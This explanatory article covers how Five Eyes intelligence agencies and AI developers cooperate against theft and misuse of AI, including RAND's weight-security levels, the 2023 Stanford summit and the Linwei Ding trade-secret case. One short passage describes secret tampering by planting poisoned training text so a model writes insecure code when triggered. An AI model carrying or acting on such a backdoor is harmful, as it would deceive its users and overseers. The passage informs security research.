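# Cooperation between intelligence agencies and AI developers against technology theft and misuse

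## Who the agencies and developers are, and what each can offer the other

Cooperation between intelligence agencies and artificial intelligence (AI) developers means that governments' intelligence, cyber-security and police bodies exchange information, access and technical help with the companies that train AI models. Its main aims are to stop hostile states from stealing the technology and to stop criminals and foreign agents from using it to do harm. Agencies know things about hostile states that a company would struggle to find out, and companies have the models and the records of who uses them and for what.

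*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how an exchange might work. An intelligence agency notices a campaign of fake emails aimed at AI companies and writes a report that leaves out how it knows. A lead agency passes the report to the companies, whose security teams search their systems and report back, even if they found nothing. The lead agency then removes the companies' names, tells the intelligence services what the companies found, and sends more detail to any company that found traces of the attacker.

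The most important companies here are the frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which train the most capable general models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on security through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose director described it to a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. All of these firms are American, and so is most of the public evidence.

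### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It began in February 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, when American codebreakers visited their British counterparts at Bletchley Park. The two sides shared some of their most valuable secrets: the British had broken the German Enigma cipher, and the Americans had broken the Japanese cipher known as Purple. The two governments wrote down the arrangement in 1943 and signed its permanent successor, the UKUSA agreement, on 5 March 1946. Under it, the members exchange what they learn from foreign communications, including raw intercepts, broken codes and translations. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The name comes from a marking that restricted secret papers to the eyes of those five countries. The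 governments kept the agreement so secret that Australia's prime minister learned of it only in 1973, and published the text in 2010.

UKUSA covers only signals intelligence. Other agencies joined the partnership by routinely working together, and "Five Eyes" now loosely means all the intelligence agencies of the five countries, including the security services that catch spies at home. Cyber agencies joined more directly, because the agencies that intercept foreign communications usually protect their own government's systems too. When governments set up national cyber centres in the 2010s, four of the five countries ended up with theirs inside the signals-intelligence agency, and those centres inherited its foreign ties. In May 2023, for example, cyber agencies from all five countries issued a joint public warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that was targeting American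 infrastructure.

Something a developer tells one government may well reach four others, but the United States has often withheld material from its Commonwealth partners.

### Four kinds of agency

The five countries divide the work in much the same way.

| Country | Security service | Signals-intelligence agency | Civilian cyber agency | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI | NSA | CISA | FBI |
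| United Kingdom | MI5 | GCHQ | National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ) | National Crime Agency and police forces |
| Canada | CSIS | CSE | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (part of CSE) | RCMP |
| Australia | ASIO | ASD | Australian Cyber Security Centre (part of ASD) | Australian Federal Police |
| New Zealand | NZSIS | GCSB | National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCSB) | New Zealand Police |

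A security service investigates spying and other threats at home. MI5 and its Commonwealth counterparts have no general power of arrest, so a case against a thief has to go through the police. The FBI does both security and police work, so it is the natural first call for an American company that suspects an employee.

Signals-intelligence agencies are the most likely to learn that a foreign state is targeting a particular company, because they read foreign communications. They are also the least free to explain how they know. Civilian cyber agencies mostly publish warnings, give advice and help victims. Police can arrest people and seize evidence, but they need proof that a court will accept, and intelligence often doesn't meet that standard or is too secret to present in court. Two newer bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, test AI models with developers and belong to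 none of these types.

An American developer can contact several agencies. The NSA's AI Security Center, opened in 2023, offers threat intelligence and test break-ins, mainly to defence contractors. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has run practice incidents with AI companies, and the FBI's InfraGard is a forum for operators of critical infrastructure. People whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that the number of contact points caused confusion, and the study recommends a single lead agency. In the other four countries, the cyber centre seems the obvious contact, though it is an arm of the signals-intelligence agency.

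### What thieves can take, and what counts as malicious use

A thief gets the most from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains their appeal partly by cost. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about every 750 words. A thief pays only the running cost. However, weights fill terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block.

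Training methods are much smaller and much harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve models, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study identifies 44 ways to steal them. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

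Chip designs are a third target. Google, for example, designs its own AI processors. A rival that obtained the plans could save years of work, although it would still need a factory able to make the chips.

The last kind of theft is distillation, in which a rival asks a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers to acquire some of the original's abilities. The rival does not need to break in or copy the weights. Each question can look like ordinary customer use, so the developer's best evidence is the pattern across many accounts.

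Malicious use differs from theft because the offender may be a paying customer who has stolen nothing. Mitch and colleagues give writing malware, creating bait for phishing emails and researching hacking operations as examples; malicious use also includes fraud, propaganda and help with weapons. Malicious hacking requests are hard to identify because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. Hacking is also where the stakes have risen fastest. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model has "critical" hacking abilities, as defined in its own safety framework (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the reasoning). Anthropic's risk policy has no separate rating for offensive hacking, but hacking drove more of the changes in its August 2026 risk report than anything else, according to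 rud.is' security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish stealing a model from secretly tampering with it. For example, an attacker could plant poisoned text in the training data so that the model later writes insecure code when given a trigger. The researchers argue that governments and companies have paid less attention to tampering than to theft.

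### How well developers protect their weights

Much of the field now uses RAND's scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop. To develop the scale, RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, collected 38 methods of stealing model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The methods include guessing passwords, bribing staff, distillation and armed break-ins.

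| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Insider-threat programme, software that limits copying, two independent layers of security |
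| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. SL4 and SL5 differ in the priority that leading states give an operation. These states can mount SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they care about most. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others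 thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state.

Developers tend to publish security targets, while outsiders assess the security they have achieved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3. By 2026 the newsletter Attack Surface AI put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If both are right, the industry gained a level in two years but still could not expect to keep out a determined state. Even the SL3 rating may be too high, since the same newsletter reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group got access through a contractor to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model meant only for selected organisations.

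Security targets differ from company to company. According to an undated review by AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, with SL4 for when AI does AI research almost without people. The same reviewer thought OpenAI's security commitments sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI has since written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, which also call for adequate cyber-security. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy requires protection against the company's own insiders and encourages the whole industry to move towards SL4.

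When Anthropic (2026) announced that policy in February, it conceded that it might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone and cited RAND's verdict on state attackers, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement. Anthropic also argues that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, since a company that restricts itself alone may fall behind, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This argument suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and RAND's verdict does not support it, because the verdict concerned the outside help a company would probably need to reach SL5, not what its rivals do. Engineers have begun work on the missing pieces, and a first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for data centres at that level, is in circulation.

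Outsiders can check very little of this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score for model weight security was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or only that it had disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their security measures to potential thieves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

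### What each side has, wants and fears

An agency's main asset is attribution, the judgement about who is behind an activity. When a developer sees forty suspicious accounts, an agency may know that they belong to one foreign unit and what that unit's superiors have asked for. Developers can do some attribution themselves, and both OpenAI and Google have published reports on state-linked users, but they can't see inside the attacker's organisation.

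Developers have information that agencies lack. Their logs show what users asked for, sometimes in plain words, along with account patterns and network addresses that other companies can search for. If an intercepted message reveals that a hacking group is planning something, the group's requests to a chatbot may show how it is developing the plan. Agencies want that early warning. They also want access to the models, to learn what an enemy could do with them and to use them in their own work.

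In return, developers want warnings they can act on, which the agencies have often failed to provide. One industry interviewee told Mitch and colleagues that government sends too much technical detail, which firms can often get for themselves, and too few assessments of whether a state is targeting them. Companies need those assessments to decide how much to spend on security. Developers could also use help that is hard to buy, such as test attacks by people who know how foreign services operate, or background checks on new staff, and they would like protection from foreign rivals that copy their products.

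Both sides have reasons to hold back. An agency fears exposing its sources, because if a company suddenly blocks the exact addresses an attacker is using, the attacker may work out that it was being monitored. A developer fears that customers will leave if they think it passes their conversations to intelligence agencies. It also fears leaks, and has some reason to, since RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. A developer that shows an agency what its model can do may also lose some control over the model, because the agency could use what it learns to argue for restrictions.

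### Classification, clearances and the Traffic Light Protocol

Governments grade secrets by the damage that disclosure would do. The American grades are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret; Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. To read a classified paper, a person needs a security clearance, which follows a background check, and a reason to know the contents. The most sensitive American intelligence stays in secure rooms, so a company's cleared security chief can read a warning there and be unable to repeat it to the engineer who could act on it. Many AI researchers are also foreign citizens, who generally cannot get an American clearance at all. Google already handles classified material, but in 2025 Mitch and colleagues thought newer developers might lack the facilities. To reach people without clearances, an agency can write a "tearline", a passage it can release without the secrets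 above it. For unclassified warnings, security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a warning may be shared. Red limits it to the named recipients. Amber allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, on a need-to-know basis, and a stricter amber limits sharing to the organisation. Green allows sharing with the wider security community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. The labels rely on trust and are not legally binding by themselves.

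### Five questions for any exchange

Agencies and developers both like to call their dealings a partnership, but the word doesn't distinguish a tip-off from a sales contract or a court order. Five questions distinguish these kinds of dealings.

1. Who held the information? It may have started with an agency, a developer, or a third party that neither controlled.
2. Which way did it move? A warning to a company and a company's report on a user carry different risks, and some exchanges run in both directions.
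3. What obliged anyone to share it? The answer can be a statute, a contract, commercial pressure or nothing at all.
4. Who gained? The benefit may go to the agency, the company, its customers or the public, and somebody else may bear the cost.
5. Who could check? A court, a legislature or an independent auditor can test an official account only if it can see the evidence.

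## The Five Eyes security chiefs' public meeting of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' security services discussed Chinese spying on stage at Stanford University in California. They meet often, but all five had never appeared together in public before. Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, had invited Mike Burgess of Australia's ASIO, David Vigneault of Canada's CSIS, Andrew Hampton of New Zealand's NZSIS and Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who runs the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, asked the questions. More than 450 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023).

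The panel was part of the FBI's Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation summit, held in Palo Alto and at Stanford on 16 and 17 October. Silicon UK reported in *Five Eyes Intelligence Heads Warn Of Chinese Cyber Espionage* that the summit's guests were business leaders, entrepreneurs, officials and academics.

During the visit, the chiefs also talked privately with 15 senior Silicon Valley executives, according to CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft*. Wray said that the services wanted to work out how to protect the companies, and that the companies explained what they needed and how they could help. CBS did not name the executives, so it is unclear whether any frontier AI developer took part.

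### Why secret services went public

McCallum and Wray had already tried the idea in London on 6 July 2022, when they spoke to business and academic leaders at MI5's headquarters. It was the first time the heads of the two services had shared a public platform. In *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads* (2022), McCallum told the audience that most of what China wanted belonged to them and not to MI5. MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018 and planned to grow as much again. Even so, he thought that expanding the agencies to handle the whole problem would be unaffordable and "wildly disproportionate" in a democracy, so the targets would have to protect themselves.

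Secret warnings could not reach many of those targets. MI5 had long protected government secrets and a small number of large companies, but McCallum said at Stanford that it now also had to think about university research, start-ups and university spin-outs. An agency can't give classified briefings to thousands of small companies whose founders have no clearances, and it may not know which companies matter. Wray said companies were most vulnerable somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a thriving business, when a foreign state is already interested in their technology but they have not yet learned to protect it.

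Publicity also brings the services information. In May 2022 MI5 released an app, Think Before You Link, to help people deal with deceptive approaches on professional networking sites. By July its users' reports had produced more than 100 new intelligence leads. The services also had political reasons for speaking publicly. McCallum used the London speech to support a National Security Bill then before Parliament.

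Vigneault found that concrete examples worked better than general warnings. He recalled that when analysts were recommending investment in China, Canadian business people had little interest in hearing intelligence officers advise caution. With Ukrainian help, his service had discovered that components from a Canadian business were guiding Russian drones. It found a way to share enough of the classified information to show this to the business leader concerned, who had known nothing about it. This was the clearest case described at the meeting of an agency giving a company specific classified information. The transcript published by the Hoover Institution (2023) attributes this answer to Wray, but the speaker is clearly Vigneault.

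### What the chiefs said about AI and companies

Wray worried about both the misuse and the theft of AI. He said that AI could already find software flaws, write code to exploit them, improve phishing emails and imitate a child's voice in a fake kidnapping call. For the moment it mostly made weak offenders competent, but he expected it to make the strongest ones more dangerous fairly soon. He also said that China was keenly interested in stealing American AI and had already stolen more personal and corporate data than any other country. Stolen AI, he said, would help China exploit that data and improve what he called the world's largest hacking programme. None of the five chiefs discussed model weights or said which parts of an AI system a thief would want most.

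McCallum declined to describe misuse in detail because he did not want to "give good ideas to bad people". He did explain that MI5 uses AI to translate thousands of hours of recordings from hidden microphones and pick out possible clues. Burgess was more cautious, saying that recognising every face in Australia would make his job easier but that he was not asking for that power. He added that a service that adopted new tools too eagerly could lose the public's consent.

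The chiefs also wanted help from companies. Vigneault said that his engineers had to get over their reluctance to use technology they had not built, since private firms would always innovate faster. Hampton said that New Zealand's cyber agency sends live threat intelligence to network operators and IT service providers, which use it to protect all their customers. According to Wray, each of the FBI's 56 field offices has one coordinator for business and another for universities, and some of the more sophisticated companies join the FBI in operations to disrupt attackers.

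### The Secure Innovation guidance

The chiefs brought five principles for companies to follow. McCallum referred the audience to the website for them because he thought listing them on stage would be a poor use of their time. The fullest early version of the principles is *Secure Innovation* (2023), a booklet from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that gives security advice.

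1. Know the threats. Founders should consider which states, competitors and criminals might want their technology. The shared summary, NZSIS's *Five Principles to Secure Innovation*, lists seven ways in: insiders, hacking, physical access, foreign travel, investment, foreign legal systems and suppliers.
2. Secure your environment. One board member takes charge of security. The company identifies the assets it could not survive losing, limits access to people who need them and keeps separate backups. It also takes basic steps such as updating software and using multifactor login.
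3. Secure your products. The company designs security in from the start and decides how to protect its intellectual property in each country where it operates.
4. Secure your partnerships. Before working with an investor, supplier or other partner, the founders settle why they want the partner, who it really is, what they will share and how the contract will protect them.
5. Secure your growth. The company screens new staff, including temporary workers, and checks export controls and local law before entering a foreign market. It watches for unusual behaviour by computers and people, and plans on the assumption that somebody will eventually break in.

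The advice is voluntary, and it is modest for a document that names hostile states as the first threat. Its computer-security basics are close to SL1 on RAND's scale, a level that should stop amateurs, although the staff screening goes further. McCallum said that making the average start-up as hard a target as MI5 would be "a false victory". Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, makes a better argument for modest measures in *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*. It reasons that states weigh risk against benefit when they choose targets, so anything that makes detection more likely may deter them. That seems plausible for an ordinary start-up, but less so for a company with something a state badly wants.

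### A foreign offer to a ten-person company

Suppose a ten-person British company has trained a model that lets robots handle unfamiliar objects. An overseas fund offers £5 million for a fifth of the company and a seat on the board. Before signing, the fund wants its engineers to spend a week with the code and model weights.

The founders start by assessing the threat. Robots that can handle anything have military uses, so a state might be interested, though the fund may simply want a return. One founder becomes the security lead and lists what the company must protect: the weights, the training code and the recordings of robots at work. The team finds the weights on several laptops, moves them to a server that only two engineers can reach, and checks that the company, not a former contractor, owns all the code.

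Most of the founders' precautions fall under the fourth principle. They ask whose money the fund manages, what else it owns and why its engineers need the weights. Instead of handing over the weights, they could let the fund test the model in a supervised demonstration, under a contract that bars the fund from using what it learns if the deal fails.

NPSA and NCSC include a real case that shows the risk of transferring technology before a sale is complete. Smiths (Harlow), a British engineering firm, agreed to a Chinese takeover in 2017 and began sharing its technology before the deal closed. According to McCallum's 2022 speech, the buyer paid £3 million for quality-control procedures and training courses, received more know-how and then abandoned the deal. The firm had meanwhile lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the buyer, and it went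 into administration in 2020.

AI is one of 17 sensitive areas under Britain's National Security and Investment Act. An investor must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in one of these areas, and a 20 per cent stake is below that threshold. But ministers can still examine a smaller deal if it gives the investor material influence, which a board seat might do, so the founders would be wise to notify the government voluntarily. They should also find out whether showing the technology to foreign engineers requires an export licence. If the deal goes through, the company will need to screen the people it hires with the money.

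A ten-person startup can search company registers, but it has no way of learning whether a fund answers to a foreign intelligence service. MI5 might know, and in 2022 McCallum invited companies to contact its advisers, even through LinkedIn. But if the advisers recommend refusing the investment, the founders still have to find £5 million elsewhere.

### Later versions, 2024 to 2026

On 28 October 2024, the five countries turned the guidance into a shared campaign, according to *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) by ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI said that companies would get consistent advice wherever they worked. The campaign also covered investors, who can insist on security before funding a company. In New Zealand, the minister Judith Collins told start-ups that working securely might make them more attractive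 to investors (RNZ, 2024).

Britain has done the most to add practical help. It published scenarios, an action plan and advice on background checks, which ARIA, a public research funder, included in its own list of security actions. Since July 2025, small technology companies, including AI companies, have been able to apply for a security review. An approved reviewer visits, writes a confidential report and checks progress six months later. The company pays £500 and the government pays £2,500, which covers the review but not any improvements it recommends. Innovate UK opened another round in October 2026 with more than 300 places, and the scheme should reach up to 1,000 organisations by 2029. Companies get no certificate, because nobody tests whether they did what the reviewer recommended.

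On 3 June 2026 the five services also issued a narrower joint warning about how Chinese military intelligence officers pose as recruiters online, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026).

### What evidence the chiefs gave

Burgess described the most recent case, a plot against a prestigious Australian research institution that he said ASIO had stopped in September 2023. He said a visiting professor, who was a genuine academic, had also been working for Chinese intelligence. "Their spymaster gave them money and a shopping list of intelligence requirements," Burgess told reporters, according to RNZ's *Chinese agent caught infiltrating Australian research institution, spy chief claims* (2023). ASIO and the institution worked together to remove the academic from the country before any harm was done. *ASIO chief reveals Chinese interference plot details* (Giannini, 2023) adds that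 the academic's research assignment matched the shopping list. Burgess did not name the professor or the institution, and there was no trial to test his account.

Burgess also described, again without naming it, an Australian company that made something like a motion detector. At a conference, a stranger offered to share information with an employee and plugged a USB stick into the employee's laptop. Malware on the stick later helped thieves steal the company's designs. Chinese intelligence gave the designs to a state-owned manufacturer, and the Australian company learned of the theft when customers returned broken copies of its product.

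Wray said that FBI investigations into Chinese theft of secrets had risen by about 1,300 per cent over several years, that the bureau had recently been opening a new one about every 12 hours, and that roughly 2,000 were active. These figures are hard to interpret without a starting figure or the number of cases that ended in charges. They also partly reflect the FBI's own effort, since a service that assigns more people to China will open more cases. MI5's sevenfold increase has the same problem, as McCallum had said that the service had more than doubled its work on China. ASIO reported fewer major disruptions of espionage and foreign interference, with seven in 2023 against 12 a year earlier.

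*Five Eyes security alliance warn of ‘unprecedented’ Chinese spying* (Moon, 2023) cites a much smaller total of 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000, and notes that experts are unsure how much the spying costs. The two totals measure different things, and much espionage never becomes public.

None of the thefts the chiefs described in detail was of AI technology. In March 2024, five months after the summit, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets.

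### Whether anyone changed their behaviour

The best figures are for British universities and come from Trusted Research, an earlier campaign that began in 2019. McCallum told the Stanford audience that 84 per cent of universities that had received the campaign's guidance had adjusted how they make decisions. NPSA's *Trusted Research Evaluation Framework* is more cautious, reporting that 84 per cent of institutions in a survey by the research managers' association "had begun to change their processes". This figure is self-reported and does not show how many institutions completed the changes. A briefing by the Russell Group (2024), an association of research universities, gives firmer evidence. It describes a screening exercise that covered 3,160 overseas collaborations and referred some to senior leaders. Universities have also started to ask for help, and they raised most of the detailed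 cases handled by the UK government team that advises on research risks. AI is among the team's main topics.

There is less evidence about companies, and it isn't encouraging. In July 2025, nearly two years after the summit, 39 per cent of companies had only one protective security or cyber measure and 55 per cent did not screen new staff, according to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether this was an improvement.

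After a 2023 pilot of the security reviews, 98 per cent of participating companies said they knew enough to identify threats, and the same share promised further action. In the announcement of these results, the security minister said that 98 per cent of businesses lacked that knowledge, which seems to reverse the pilot's finding. But the companies had volunteered, and their promises don't show that they improved their security. The results of the six-month follow-up visits would be better evidence if the government published them.

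Frontier developers probably had little to learn from a booklet for start-ups. If the summit affected them, it was more likely through the private meetings.

### Objections and replies

The public had to take most of this on trust. The services usually answer that details would expose sources, but some cases have reached court. An American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets, and another convicted the wind-turbine maker Sinovel in 2018 of stealing an American company's technology. These verdicts show that Chinese theft happens and can ruin a business, but they don't prove Burgess's claim that it is the largest theft of intellectual property in human history.

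Some researchers doubt that there is much to steal from universities. Laurenceson (2024), in *Unis take foreign interference risks seriously*, points out that Chinese spies can read Australian findings in open journals. He also warns that nervous university managers may lead researchers to censor themselves and avoid useful work with Chinese colleagues. The point about journals is a good one for published science but applies much less to AI companies, which keep their most valuable weights and training methods secret.

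The most serious objection is that such warnings cast suspicion on people of Chinese origin. The US Justice Department had recently faced a similar objection to its China Initiative, which it launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. Prosecutors also used the initiative against academics whom they accused of hiding Chinese ties from research funders rather than spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the following month, though the investigations continued. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one name had encouraged a harmful belief that the department treated people with ties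 to China differently.

At Stanford, Rice raised the risk of stigmatising people of Chinese origin. Wray replied that the threat came from the Chinese government and "sure as heck" not from Chinese Americans, who were often its victims. He said that after a student praised the Tiananmen Square protesters on an American campus, the security services visited the student's parents in China within a day. Vigneault agreed that nobody should stigmatise a whole people. Earlier, though, he had said that Chinese law forces "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to help its intelligence services. China's 2017 intelligence law refers to organisations and citizens, not to everyone of Chinese descent. Anyone who believed Vigneault's version would have grounds to suspect every colleague with a Chinese surname. His practical advice was better: Canadian funding rules consider whether a researcher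 works for one of seven universities linked to the Chinese military, not the researcher's ancestry.

After the summit, China's embassy in Washington rejected "groundless allegations and smears" and said that China was committed to protecting intellectual property. In 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama had agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023). China's embassy in London responded more bluntly to the June 2026 bulletin, calling the warning "malicious slander" and the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence organisation, according to Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders*.

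The chiefs had already conceded that all nations spy. They objected to a state stealing from private companies and handing the results to its own manufacturers, as in Burgess's story of the motion detectors. Because Burgess named neither the victim nor the manufacturer, Beijing could dismiss the story without having to answer it.

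## Theft by insiders: the Google and OpenAI cases

Criminal cases provide much of what the chiefs' stories at Stanford lacked: a named suspect, dated events and evidence that a defence lawyer can challenge. Two American cases show in detail what happens when an AI company suspects an employee. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the designs of the company's AI data centres. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He has not stood trial.

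### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps its data centres run AI efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential files about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such files to a personal Google Cloud account for almost a year, starting on 21 May 2022. The files covered Google's AI processor, the TPU, its systems built around other companies' graphics chips, and a network card that moves data between machines. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

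He copied text from Google's documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the new files no longer looked like Google documents.

Published totals of what he took vary because they count different things. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The trade secrets at issue in the trial were in a smaller set of 105 documents.

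About three weeks after Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young AI company in Beijing, offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai to build software for AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. He sent Zhisuan colleagues a document that included this line about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

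### How Google found out

Google noticed nothing for 18 months. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. That same day, for the third time that week, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the California office to make it look as if he was working there.

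Ding kept his network access for three more weeks. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned, by means the indictment does not specify, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company only then locked his laptop, searched the logs it already had and found the earlier uploads.

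A Google spokesman said that the company "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). The exact date of the referral is not public, but Google and the FBI acted quickly after 29 December. Google's security staff collected Ding's work devices from his home on 4 January. FBI agents searched the home on 6 January, the day before his flight. A week later, they used another warrant to open his cloud accounts, including the private account on Google's own servers where he had kept the company's secrets.

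No intelligence agency appears in this case. The information went from Google to the government, and the FBI contributed legal powers that Google lacked. It could search a home and arrest a suspect, and it made the arrest in March 2024.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors began with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 a grand jury approved a new indictment with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets.

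American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Prosecutors therefore used several paragraphs of the indictment to describe Google's guards, badge readers and staff training. The Ding and Alfozan cases together involve four possible crimes, although nobody has charged either man with being a foreign agent.

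| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, meant someone other than the owner to profit, and knew that this would injure the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | 15 years |
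| Acting as an undeclared foreign agent | The defendant agreed to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control, without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |
| Intercepting oral communications | The defendant intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to capture a private conversation | 5 years |

Ding asked the court to dismiss the economic espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors needed to prove only what Ding intended or knew.

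At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Google and the prosecutors were treating breaches of staff rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

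Chhabria threw out the espionage half of the verdict on 20 August because of the gap in time between the copying and the evidence about the Chinese state. Ding had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence came from the last months of 2023, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to work with two state-controlled bodies. Prosecutors argued that he had meant to work with the state from the start, and that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. But at a hearing in June the judge told them that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

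One of Ding's lawyers said that prosecutors could have solved this problem with a few sentences at trial. That may not have been enough, because Chhabria doubted the link to the state. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

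The theft convictions survived, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervision, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (*Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*). The sentence was still above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a "systematic, brazen" theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*; Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's loss in dollars, which may be hard to show when a company still has its files.

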